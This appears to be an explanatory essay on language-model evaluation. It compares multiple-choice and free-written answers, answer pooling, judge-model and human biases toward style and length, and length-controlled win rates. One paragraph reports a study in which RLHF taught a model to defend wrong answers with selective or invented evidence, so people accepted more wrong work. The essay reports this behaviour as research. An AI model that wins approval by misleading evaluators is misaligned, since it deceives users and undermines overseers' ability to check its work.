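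Scoring by probability is a particular problem for process supervision because it leaves out any benefit that depends on writing the steps. If the earlier egg problem appeared in a letter-probability test, a model that had learned to work in steps would have to favour the letter next to 31 before writing any steps.

Answering without written reasoning may lower scores only slightly on many school science questions, since a model can recall that iron makes up most of the Earth's core without working anything out. Still, when xFinder was used to extract answers from the ARC-Challenge responses, the eight models in Molfese and colleagues' study averaged 75.1% when they reasoned in writing and 71.8% when they had to answer in a fixed format.

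OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which normally reasons in writing before it answers, may be an example of a larger loss. In tests by Janeiro and colleagues using separate scoring, it scored 57.4% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 66.2% for the older Llama 3.1 70B. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. It also does not establish that GPT-OSS knows less school science.

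The two ARC-Challenge scores in the opening case probably did not come from separate scoring, because both were above 80%. Borchmann listed results with and without separate scoring for 12 models. None scored above 71% with separate scoring, while most scored about 80% or more when shown the options. If Halawi and colleagues used letter probabilities, the process-supervised model could not write out any steps. If they extracted choices from written responses, its training on intermediate steps may have made its choices harder to find.

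The second possibility could produce a gap close to the 3.5 points in the opening case. When Molfese and colleagues had models reason in writing, pattern matching scored them an average of 3.2 points lower on ARC-Challenge than xFinder did. The process-supervised model was marked wrong on about 229 questions. One person could read those responses in a day and count how many contained the right answer in a form that the scoring program missed.

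## Does picking the right option show that a model could have written the answer?

Even when a scoring program reads every choice correctly, a multiple-choice score measures only how often a model picks the right answer from a list. Chatbot users seldom supply a list. Most models do worse without the options, and some lose much more accuracy than others, so one model can outscore another on a multiple-choice benchmark and still write fewer correct answers.

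### Two different tasks

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses sets to describe the difference between picking an answer and writing one. Every question has a set of correct answers, which can be very large because people can state the same fact in many ways. For "Why does a bicycle slow down sooner on gravel?", the set includes "more friction", "the gravel drags on the tyres" and thousands of other answers. To write an answer, a model has to produce a member of this set from the question alone.

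A multiple-choice question supplies one correct answer along with a few wrong ones, known as distractors. The model only has to rank the correct answer above those distractors, which it can do without establishing why that answer is right. A model that could reliably judge any proposed answer could solve every multiple-choice question by checking the options one at a time, but solving such questions doesn't require that ability. For example, a model that picks "friction" over "magnetism" and "sunlight" might still accept a subtler wrong answer that wasn't among the options.

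Writing an answer can be easier than picking the right option when a question has many right answers, because the model can give any one it knows. A model asked to name a mammal can write "dog", while a multiple-choice question about mammals might require it to know that an echidna is one.

### What guessing adds

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random among m options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

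k + (1 − k)/m

With k = 0.6 and four options, accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7, so a model that knows 60% of the answers scores 70%. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of knowledge from a score: k = (m × accuracy − 1)/(m − 1).

Random guessing raises scores but can't change the expected order of two models, because the one that can answer more questions without guessing still scores higher. Eliminating wrong options can change the order. On four-option questions, a model that can answer 60% without guessing and picks at random on the rest would score 0.60 + 0.40/4 = 70% on average. A model that can answer only 55% without guessing would average 0.55 + 0.45/2 = 77.5% if it could rule out two of the three wrong options on the rest.

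The formula can be very inaccurate for current models. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 981 exam questions with five options each and then with ten. If the model had either known each answer or guessed at random, its score would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Instead, it fell from 93.7% to 83.1%. The model evidently chose some of the new wrong options on questions it had previously got right. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of options, because the ten-option version also shuffled their order, and some of the added options may have been defensible answers.

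### Clues in the options

Chandak and colleagues also measured how often a model could pick the correct option without seeing the question. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on lists of options with the correct one marked, then tested it on lists it had not seen.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only, after training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
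| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the added wrong options, which may have made the right answer easier to spot. One biology question asks which components bacterial cells lack. The correct option lists six components, and each of the nine wrong options lists three. In a chemistry question, the correct option is "0" and all the others end in "J/K". The classifier scored 87% on HellaSwag and even higher on GoldenSwag, a version of HellaSwag meant to remove flaws of this kind.

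These figures show that the clues exist, but not that ordinary models use them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when it saw only the answer options. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built a set of 820 commonsense questions to catch models that relied on such clues. They tested 12 models and found no sign that the models relied on them when they could also see the question. Such clues alone probably can't explain high leaderboard positions.

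Options can help in other ways, however. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared formats across 27 models and 15 benchmarks. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score well above their free-text results because they used information in the options.

The chemistry question shows one way this can happen. The problem is to find the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen doubles its volume under certain conditions. Without options, Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.89 J/K, which is the change for the gas alone. The correct total, including the surroundings, is zero. None of the ten options is 2.89, so a model that could see them would have reason to suspect a mistake and try again. Chandak and colleagues observed that models often do this, which makes their responses longer.

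### Grading what the model writes

Removing the options removes these aids, but the written answers then need grading. In answer matching, the grading model, or matcher, only has to check whether the written answer means the same as the reference answer, so it doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. A judge model without a reference must be able to solve it, or else accept an answer because it sounds right.

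Chandak and colleagues tested grading methods on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. A program can check the final answers by fixed rules, so it was clear which ones were correct. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempted the problems, and the researchers compared each method's verdict on each question with the program's.

Simple percentage agreement can mislead here. If a model is right 70% of the time, a grader that marks everything correct agrees with the truth 70% of the time. Scott's π corrects for this:

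π = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of questions on which the two graders agree. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, r² + (1 − r)², where r is the average of the two graders' rates of marking answers correct. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and a π of 0 means no more agreement than chance. The grader that marks everything correct gets −0.18.

| Method | Agreement with the truth (π) |
|---|---|
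| Separate scoring of each option | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice with the options shown | 0.26 |
| Each option judged true or false on its own | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters as a matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a matcher | 0.98 |

Without the reference answer, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, was a much less accurate judge than a tiny model that had it. When DeepSeek-V3 was also given the reference, it did about as well as the tiny model, so having the reference evidently mattered far more than the size of the grader.

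In about 85% of the errors under multiple choice, the model picked the right option but could not write the right answer. Its free-form accuracy was about 52%. Together with the π of 0.26, these figures imply that the model picked the right option on roughly 76 of every 100 problems. It could solve roughly 47 of those in writing, but not the other 29. On roughly five more problems, it wrote the right answer but picked a wrong option.

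Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, almost the true figure, but its π was only 0.43. A method can therefore get a model's average accuracy nearly right while crediting it for the wrong questions.

Mathematics suits answer matching because most answers are short and unique. For MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, two of the researchers graded responses from four models by hand. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as closely as the two humans agreed with each other, while judges without reference answers agreed less. But the comparison covered only questions that had a single right answer and made sense without options, which left 493 of 800 from MMLU-Pro and 126 of 198 from GPQA-Diamond, with fewer from law, history and psychology. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could fool a matcher by writing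 something vague or giving several answers at once.

They then ranked 17 models by both methods, and several models moved further than chance would readily explain. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose when they had to write their answers. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell on MMLU-Pro, while WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond. When the researchers put back the questions they had filtered out, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B also dropped considerably on MMLU-Pro. The models that rose are commercial chat products, and Chandak and colleagues suggest that the developers of these models had tuned them for conversation. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and all the models in the ranking are now old.

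### The same questions in both formats

Other studies have asked models the same questions with and without options. In an early one, *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), three models answered 100 questions about maternity and infant care, and people graded the written answers. All three models did better with options. The question-by-question correlation between a model's results in the two formats ranged from 0.33 to 0.70, where 1 would mean that every question had the same outcome in both.

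Rankings can stay the same despite this kind of disagreement. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots, with web search switched on, about BBC reports from the same day. On one day in April 2026 they ran the test both with five answer options and without options, producing 850 pairs of results. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three judge models graded the answers. The judges compared each answer with the correct one, which is a form of answer matching. All three produced the same ranking of the chatbots as multiple choice did.

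The chatbots differed widely in ability, which makes a stable ranking more likely. In the main two-week study, their multiple-choice scores ranged from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Weaker chatbots also tended to lose more points without the options (22 for GPT-4o mini, 11 for Gemini 3 Pro), so removing them mostly widened the gaps between chatbots. A single day's questions, at most 150 per chatbot, are too few to establish the order of the chatbots with the closest scores.

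The results were less orderly in *LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about recordings ten minutes to more than two hours long. Each of its 1,080 questions came in both formats, and judge models graded the written answers against a list of required points. The pairs of results for the five commercial models divided as follows.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
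| Right option, good written answer | 21% |
| Wrong option, poor written answer | 15% |
| Right option, poor written answer | 19% |
| Wrong option, good written answer | 6% |
| Partly correct written answer | about 39% |

Picking the right option was weak evidence of a good written answer. Given one question that a model got right in multiple-choice form and one that it got wrong, its written answer to the first was better about 65% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance.

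One question asked when the first customer testimonial begins. Given four times to choose from, all five models correctly picked 08:12. Without options, their answers ranged from 01:14 to 08:44, and none was right. Two models quoted the testimonial's opening sentence but gave the wrong time for it. The models could apparently recognise a plausible time without being able to work out the correct one themselves.

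Options can also mislead a model that knows the answer. On one summary question, all five models wrote the correct answer when they had no options, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong option when the same answer appeared in a list. Someone who saw only the multiple-choice result would conclude that the four models had misunderstood the recording.

Gemini 3 Flash ranked fourth of the five models on multiple choice, at 66.3%, and first on written answers, at 54.6%. The other four stayed in the same order. Much of Gemini's rise seems to come from accurate timestamps, which the grading rewarded. It was the only model whose timestamps did not get less accurate in longer recordings. So the written test differed in format and also measured a somewhat different skill. *LongAudioSpan* covers only audio, and school science questions rarely depend on exactly when something happens.

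Smaller studies of images and video also found disagreements in both directions. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 55.5% with options and 45.0% without them on 200 questions about space and movement in video. Yet when it picked a wrong option, its free-form answer to the same question was at least partly correct 37% of the time. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven models on six difficult patient cases in both formats. Sixteen of the 42 verdicts changed between formats, ten in favour of written answers and six in favour of multiple choice. This is weak evidence that writing was easier, because six of those ten came from one case about a patient's neck and some of the changes could be ordinary variation between runs.

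### Making elimination harder

Answer pooling is meant to keep the exact grading of multiple choice while giving less credit for eliminating wrong options. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) combine the options from several questions about the same passage, image or topic into one list. The model must assign an option to each question and can use each option only once.

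Suppose a story comes with the questions "Where did Anna hide the key?" and "Where did Tom find the letter?" In an ordinary test, a model might answer the first question by ruling out three unlikely places. A pooled test also lists the options from the second question, and several of those could plausibly hide a key.

When N questions share a pool of M options, the chance of guessing every answer correctly is (M − N)!/M!. For five questions with four options each, this is about one in 1.9 million, compared with about one in a thousand in the ordinary format. Eltahir and colleagues use the term "elimination credit" for the accuracy a model loses when the options are pooled.

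The researchers tested 18 models on eight benchmarks, and every model lost accuracy on every benchmark it took. On QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. To check whether longer lists and more complicated instructions were responsible, the researchers kept the pools the same size but replaced every wrong option with the right answer to an unrelated question. Every text model then scored at least as well on QuALITY as it had in the ordinary format, so the plausible wrong options must have caused the losses.

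The two formats ranked the models similarly on the text benchmarks, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 means the same order. On image and video benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.65 and 0.82. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b led Google's Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points on QuALITY and trailed it by 2.1 after pooling, but this reversal is doubtful because Eltahir and colleagues advise against interpreting differences below 3 points. A clearer reversal occurred on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, where InternVL3-8B led Qwen3.5-4B by 6.3 points in the ordinary format and trailed it by 4.8 in the pooled one.

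The models answered with written reasoning switched off or set to a minimum, so the losses might be smaller in normal use. Pooling also still tests whether a model can pick the right answer. A model that recognises the right place among twenty may be unable to name it without seeing the options, as happened with the testimonial at 08:12.

### The case for keeping multiple choice

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, argue that researchers should reform multiple choice and use it less, but not abandon it. They estimate that at most 7.2% of the queries in a collection of ChatGPT conversations ask the model to evaluate or compare something, while 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 were multiple choice. But they consider well-made multiple-choice questions suitable for comprehension, for checking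 objective facts, and for real tasks that consist of choosing, such as judging between answers or ranking search results.

Their proposed repairs come mostly from school testing. Question writers would follow published rules for making wrong options plausible and free of giveaways. Scoring would discourage guessing, for example by deducting points for wrong answers and letting a model decline to answer. With four options and a deduction of a third of a point, a random guess earns 1/4 − (3/4 × 1/3) = 0 on average. A model that can rule out two wrong options and guesses between the other two still earns 1/2 − (1/2 × 1/3) = 1/3 on average, so the deduction removes the expected gain from blind guessing but not from guessing after elimination.

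They would also have models explain their choices. In one of their examples, a model is asked what heat, light and sound are all forms of. It picks "fuel" but explains that all three are forms of energy, the correct answer. An ordinary benchmark would give this answer no credit, while a grader who reads the explanation could give partial credit. The paper is a position paper and does not test whether these changes would make multiple-choice scores better predictors of what models write. Grading explanations would also bring back the problem of finding a reliable judge.

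### When the order changes

Removing the options reverses the ranking of two models only if the higher-scoring model loses more points than the other, and the difference is larger than its original lead. If A leads B by 5 points and loses 20 without options, B overtakes it by losing fewer than 15. In the news study and on QuALITY, the weaker models usually lost more, so scores fell but the order stayed mostly the same. Reversals are more likely between models that have similar scores with options but differ in how much the options help them.

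Training can create such a difference. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of one model, GLM4-9B, on questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained one copy on the questions only in multiple-choice form, and the others also on true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open versions of some or all of the questions. They then tested every copy on new questions in each format, and three judge models graded the open answers against a reference answer.

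| Training | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.7% | 26.6% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 26.6% |
| 30% of questions in all four formats | 51.6% | 30.7% |
| All questions in all four formats | 52.7% | 34.2% |

Training only on multiple choice added 5.5 points in that format and nothing on open questions. The copies in the second and third rows were trained on the same number of examples, but which one scores higher depends on the format. The copy trained only on multiple choice leads by 1.6 points when questions include options and trails by 4.1 when they don't. The 1.6-point lead could disappear in another training run, but the same pattern appeared, with smaller gaps, on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate collection of reasoning tasks.

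The two models in the opening case were also fairly close on the benchmark and differed in their training. The directly trained model led by 3.5 points on ARC-Challenge, so it would fall behind if removing the options lowered its score by over 3.5 points more than the process-supervised model's. By Borchmann's sorting, about 800 of the 1,172 questions make sense without their options, enough for a useful test with answer matching. If the process-supervised model wrote more correct answers, the multiple-choice format would explain much of the conflict between the two results. If it still trailed, its preference win would need another explanation.

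## What do people and model judges reward in a long answer?

Researchers can find out what a judge rewards by changing only one feature of an answer and having the judge score it again.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) used Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 questions on which a judge model compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. They took the answers of a high-scoring, fine-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and altered every answer in one of four ways. The researchers added the factual errors themselves, for example by changing "always" to "never". GPT-4o mini made the other changes, with instructions to keep every factual claim, and also judged the results.

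| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The losses are relative to the original score, so a model that scored 40 would fall to about 35 with the factual errors and to below 2 with the sarcasm.

The sarcasm ran through the whole answer, while the error affected one claim among many, so these results don't show that the judge weighted tone seven times as heavily as truth. GPT-4o mini may also have failed to detect some errors, since it is a small model and had no reference answer. These explanations don't account as easily for the result for compressed answers, which kept their claims and were still penalised almost five times as much as the wrong ones. However, an answer compressed "as much as possible" probably leaves out some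 explanation that a reader would want.

Feuer and colleagues also asked four judge models to rate separate qualities alongside their overall verdict. Across the tested models, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. These correlations can't establish that style caused the verdicts, because the same judges gave all the ratings, and a favorable overall verdict may raise a judge's other ratings.

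### Formatting and length

Many chatbots write in markdown, a simple code that produces headings, bullet points and bold text. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had a model write 50 answers in both markdown and plain prose, with the same content, and showed each pair to five judge models in both orders. Two people also read 30 of the pairs. On those 30, the people chose markdown 57% of the time, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judge models chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

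The human figure is weak evidence. One of the two people was Soumik, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. Even if their 60 verdicts were independent, the 95% interval for the figure would run from about 44% to 69%. A judge that picks markdown 97% of the time clearly differs from these two readers, but one that picks it 73% of the time may not.

Some of the judges' preference for markdown may also be reasonable. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose it every time for mathematics, where a list of steps can help a reader. For creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o tended to choose prose. Asking the judges to reason step by step before choosing weakened the preference for markdown in Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not remove it.

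Soumik tested length in two ways. In 50 pairs, a model expanded a short answer without adding new facts, so a judge had little reason to prefer the longer version. In another 25, Soumik cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete. The middle column below is the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the percentage in which it chose the shorter one.

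| Judge | Padded pairs: lean towards the longer answer | Cut pairs: chose the complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −4 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | 100% |

All five judges recognised a more complete answer, but only the Llama and Gemini models leaned towards padding. GPT-4o's −4 is a net two pairs out of 50. Soumik's results suggest that a preference for longer answers depends on the judge, although many researchers have treated it as a general trait of judge models since 2023. That year, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues found in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did. The five judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones need separate testing.

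GPT-4o does lean towards longer answers when the answers are natural. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) compared its choices with people's and found 419 disagreements. GPT-4o picked the longer answer in 248 of these, and people picked it in the other 171. A judge that is neutral about padding but favours longer natural answers may be responding to the extra content that usually comes with length. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different prompts and questions.

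Preferring headings and length is also different from recognising good prose. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a ByteDance study, covers 1,800 pairs of stories, poems and other creative texts without obvious errors. Trained annotators had rated one text in each pair as more creative. The researchers tried to match the texts for length, although the preferred texts varied much more in length. Fourteen judge models picked the annotators' favourite only 53.9% of the time on average. So when someone says that a preference test measures "writing quality", it matters which kind they mean.

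### What people reward

Learning what people reward is harder, because having them judge thousands of altered answers is expensive. One alternative is to look for patterns in choices they have already made. Jahan and colleagues collected 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, mostly from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. For a sample of 5,074 pairs, they scored each answer on nine qualities and fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the preferred answer from the differences in these scores. The regression gives each quality a weight, and the larger the weight, the more a higher score on that quality raises an answer's odds of being preferred.

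Coherence had the largest weight, 0.59, in a formula that predicted 68% of people's choices, about as many as GPT-4o did. Completeness followed at 0.41, while factuality had a weight of only 0.05.

People may care about truth more than the low weight for factuality suggests. Software estimated how factual each answer was, and measurement errors tend to shrink a quality's weight. Most forum voters also can't check an answer about tax law or black holes, so they have to judge it by its coherence. The formula gave relevance a weight of −0.31, which probably means the nine qualities overlap too much to take each weight literally.

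An assertive tone can make people miss errors too. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by having language models write answers in more and less assertive tones. Crowdworkers rated the answers and marked the errors. Compared with more careful expert checks, they missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive. A model could therefore win votes by sounding sure, even if its answers are no more accurate than its rival's.

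Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly, can make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems, before and after RLHF. After RLHF, people approved of the model's work more often, but it was correct no more often. The share of wrong work that they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. On the reading questions, the model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

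The time limit probably made these mistakes more common, but most people who vote between two chatbot answers are also in a hurry. A preference test with hurried judges can therefore reward a model for becoming more persuasive.

Judgments also depend on the instructions judges receive, which papers often omit. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from language-technology conferences in which people had evaluated long texts. Only about half included the evaluators' guidelines or gave a reason for choosing the qualities being rated. When a paper reports only that people preferred a model's answers, readers often can't tell whether those people were supposed to check the facts.

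### What experts see

Experts can catch errors that other readers miss in a fluent answer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes about public contracts. The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions and a written ruling on an invented case. The official examining committee marked the rulings, and then GPT-4o marked them with the marking criteria and a correct legal analysis in its prompt.

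| Model | Multiple choice | Law and reasoning, out of 90: committee / GPT-4o | Language, out of 10: committee / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 30 / 80 | 7 / 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 23 / 82 | 7 / 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 70% | 5 / 77 | 3 / 8 |

Claude ran out of time on the multiple-choice part and got 20 of its 30 answers right. Bielik is a small Polish model.

The committee's marks for GPT-4.1 and Claude were similar to GPT-4o's for language but very different for law. Out of 30 points for the use of legal provisions, the committee gave all three models zero and GPT-4o gave each of them 28. The committee said that GPT-4.1's ruling could pass for a professional document at first glance, but that the model had invented a legal problem. It also found the legal terms imprecise and the reasoning hard to follow.

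GPT-4o also gave weak and hopeless rulings nearly the same score. Its totals ranged from 85 to 90, while the committee's ranged from 8 to 37. Bielik did about as well as the larger models on multiple choice but wrote by far the worst ruling, so a preference test judged by the committee would have ranked it well below them, while one judged by GPT-4o might have come close to a draw. This is one case with three rulings and one judge model that is now old, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

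A much larger set of expert judgments gives less extreme results. In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) collected 7,323 comparisons between long answers in English and Chinese. Annotators with relevant training compared each pair with an expert-checked reference answer. They looked mainly at facts and completeness and could declare a tie. The researchers chose answers of similar quality to make the comparisons difficult.

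Three other people with doctorates matched these verdicts 80% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini, the best judge model in the main comparison, matched them 61% of the time and GPT-4o 57.5%, even though both had the reference answer. On the Chinese exam questions, GPT-4o matched them 53.2% of the time, hardly better than the 52.6% from always picking the longer answer. Judge models also rarely declared ties. When the annotators called two English answers equal, GPT-4o agreed only 9% of the time.

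A reference answer seems to help less in judging long answers than in answer matching, where the judge usually has only a short final answer to check. In a long answer, the judge has to find the important claims, check each one and decide how much an omission matters.

Even experts disagree about that last step. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid five people with graduate degrees to rank long AI-written reports that answered computer science questions. Two experts ranked each set of reports, and they agreed on 55% of the pairs. This figure includes as disagreements the cases where one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. With half credit for those cases, agreement was 83%. The experts seldom chose opposite winners, but they often disagreed about whether the difference between two reports was large enough to prefer one.

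The experts also rated separate qualities of the reports, and their ratings showed different priorities. One expert mostly preferred the more relevant and complete reports, while another cared more about whether a report's citations supported its claims.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that judge models are better substitutes for people with general knowledge of a field than for specialists. The judge's overall score agreed with 65% of the experts' preferences on questions near their own field and 57% on questions they had written about their own research. The suggestion is plausible and fits the Polish result, but these figures come from 60 and 75 pairs, so the 8-point difference could easily be chance.

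### Why judges disagree

Two judges can pick different winners because they rate the answers' qualities differently or because they give those qualities different weight. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes by having 21 judge models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness.

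In one comparison, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two answers suggesting a home workout was better. All 19 found answer B more specific, and every judge with a consistent opinion found answer A more insightful, but they weighed these qualities differently.

When two model judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Cao and colleagues then fitted attribute weights to each judge's choices, much as Jahan and colleagues had done for people. The weights were stable when the researchers split the data in half, but they differed from judge to judge. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

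When judges chose different winners, they agreed only 66% of the time about which final answer was more correct and 64% of the time about which was more factually accurate, compared with 92% about which was more harmful. Questions of correctness and accuracy have right answers, at least in principle, so at least one judge must often have been mistaken. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from judges who can't tell which answer is right, and not only from differences of taste.

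Two preference tests can therefore give different results even when the answers are the same and the judges are equally careful. Cao and colleagues raised average agreement with reference verdicts from 66.5% to 72.0% by choosing new weights for the attributes, without retraining any judge. A win rate reflects the judge's priorities as well as the quality of the answers, so the 58.2% in the opening case partly reflects GPT-4's priorities.

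### From votes to ratings

To correct a win rate for style, researchers first need a formula that connects votes with the quality of the models. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength s and assumes that only the difference between two strengths matters:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.4 gives the stronger one about a 60% chance. A program searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It can then compare models that have never been paired in a vote. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the formula gives A a 69% chance of beating C.

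Elo-style ratings put the same strengths on a wider scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The 24-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 in Arena's November 2026 ranking corresponds to a win rate of about 53% for the higher-rated model.

A single rating per model can't represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When judge models compared individual answers, Jahan and colleagues found cycles in 4.7% of GPT-4o's testable sets of three and 15.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Many of these inconsistencies should average out over thousands of votes, but a rating can still hide that a model does well against one rival and badly against another.

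### Style control

Style control adds a term for each feature that might sway the judge. With length alone, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βx))

Here x measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and β measures how strongly the votes depend on that difference. The program estimates β and the strengths together. If the same two models are compared on many prompts and A wins more often when its answer is longer, the program attributes that pattern to length. Setting x to zero then estimates how often A would win if the answers were equally long.

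Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) introduced this method on Arena in *Does Style Matter?* They divided the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so answers of 300 and 200 tokens count the same as answers of 600 and 400. They then expressed the result in standard deviations, a measure of how much it typically varies from one pair to the next. The coefficient for length was 0.249. If two models are equally strong and A's answer is one standard deviation longer, A's chance of winning is

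1 / (1 + e^−0.249) ≈ 56%

The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were much smaller, between 0.019 and 0.031. Increasing any of these by one standard deviation would raise a 50% chance of winning to less than 51%. This fits the weak preference for markdown among Soumik's two readers, and it suggests that formatting sways people much less than it sways some judge models.

If two models were otherwise evenly matched, writing answers about 1.3 standard deviations longer would be enough to give one of them a 58% win rate. The table applies Arena's coefficient for length to the 58.2% win rate in the opening case and assumes, for simplicity, that the difference in length was the same for every prompt.

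| Length of the winning model's answers | Win rate after adjusting for length |
|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations shorter | 61% |
| Equal | 58% |
| 0.5 standard deviations longer | 55% |
| 1 standard deviation longer | 52% |
| 1.3 standard deviations longer | 50% |

Length alone could therefore explain the preference win, but only if the process-supervised model's answers were much longer. The coefficient comes from human voters in 2024, while the judge in the opening case was GPT-4. If GPT-4 favored length more than those voters did, a smaller difference in length could explain the win.

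AlpacaEval, an automatic preference test in which a judge model compares each answer with a baseline model's, uses a similar correction. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the formula, which has terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt, and limits the effect of extreme differences in length. Setting the length term to zero gives the adjusted win rate.

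"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tests its length adjustment by asking the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The model's raw win rate against its ordinary answers was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail. Adjusting for length changed these rates to 41.9% and 51.6%, which removed most of the difference. The adjustment also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the adjusted scores predict human votes better, but not that they measure correctness better, because Arena's voters also have preferences about style.

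### When length is part of the improvement

The main objection to these adjustments is that the extra length may contain something that makes the answer better. Suppose a model used to skip a necessary step in its explanations, and training teaches it to include the step. Each answer becomes one standard deviation longer, and judges prefer the new answers only because they are now complete. The new model beats the old one 56% of the time. Adjusting for length with Arena's coefficient lowers this to 50%, so the score no longer shows the improvement.

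Statisticians call length a mediator in this situation, because the training improves the answers partly by making them longer. Suppose instead that the training had added a paragraph of padding, and that the judges liked long answers. The lengths and votes could be the same, and the adjusted win rate would then be the same too, but in this case 50% would be the right result. A regression on only lengths and votes cannot distinguish the two cases.

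The evidence suggests that judges reward both completeness and length itself. All of Soumik's judges usually preferred a complete answer to one cut short, as a good judge should, but some also preferred padding. In Fan and colleagues' Chinese exam questions, the longer answer was better in 52.6% of comparisons by the experts' standard of facts and completeness, and the rest included ties. Arena's coefficient of 0.249 probably reflects both a preference for length itself and a reasonable preference for answers that cover more.

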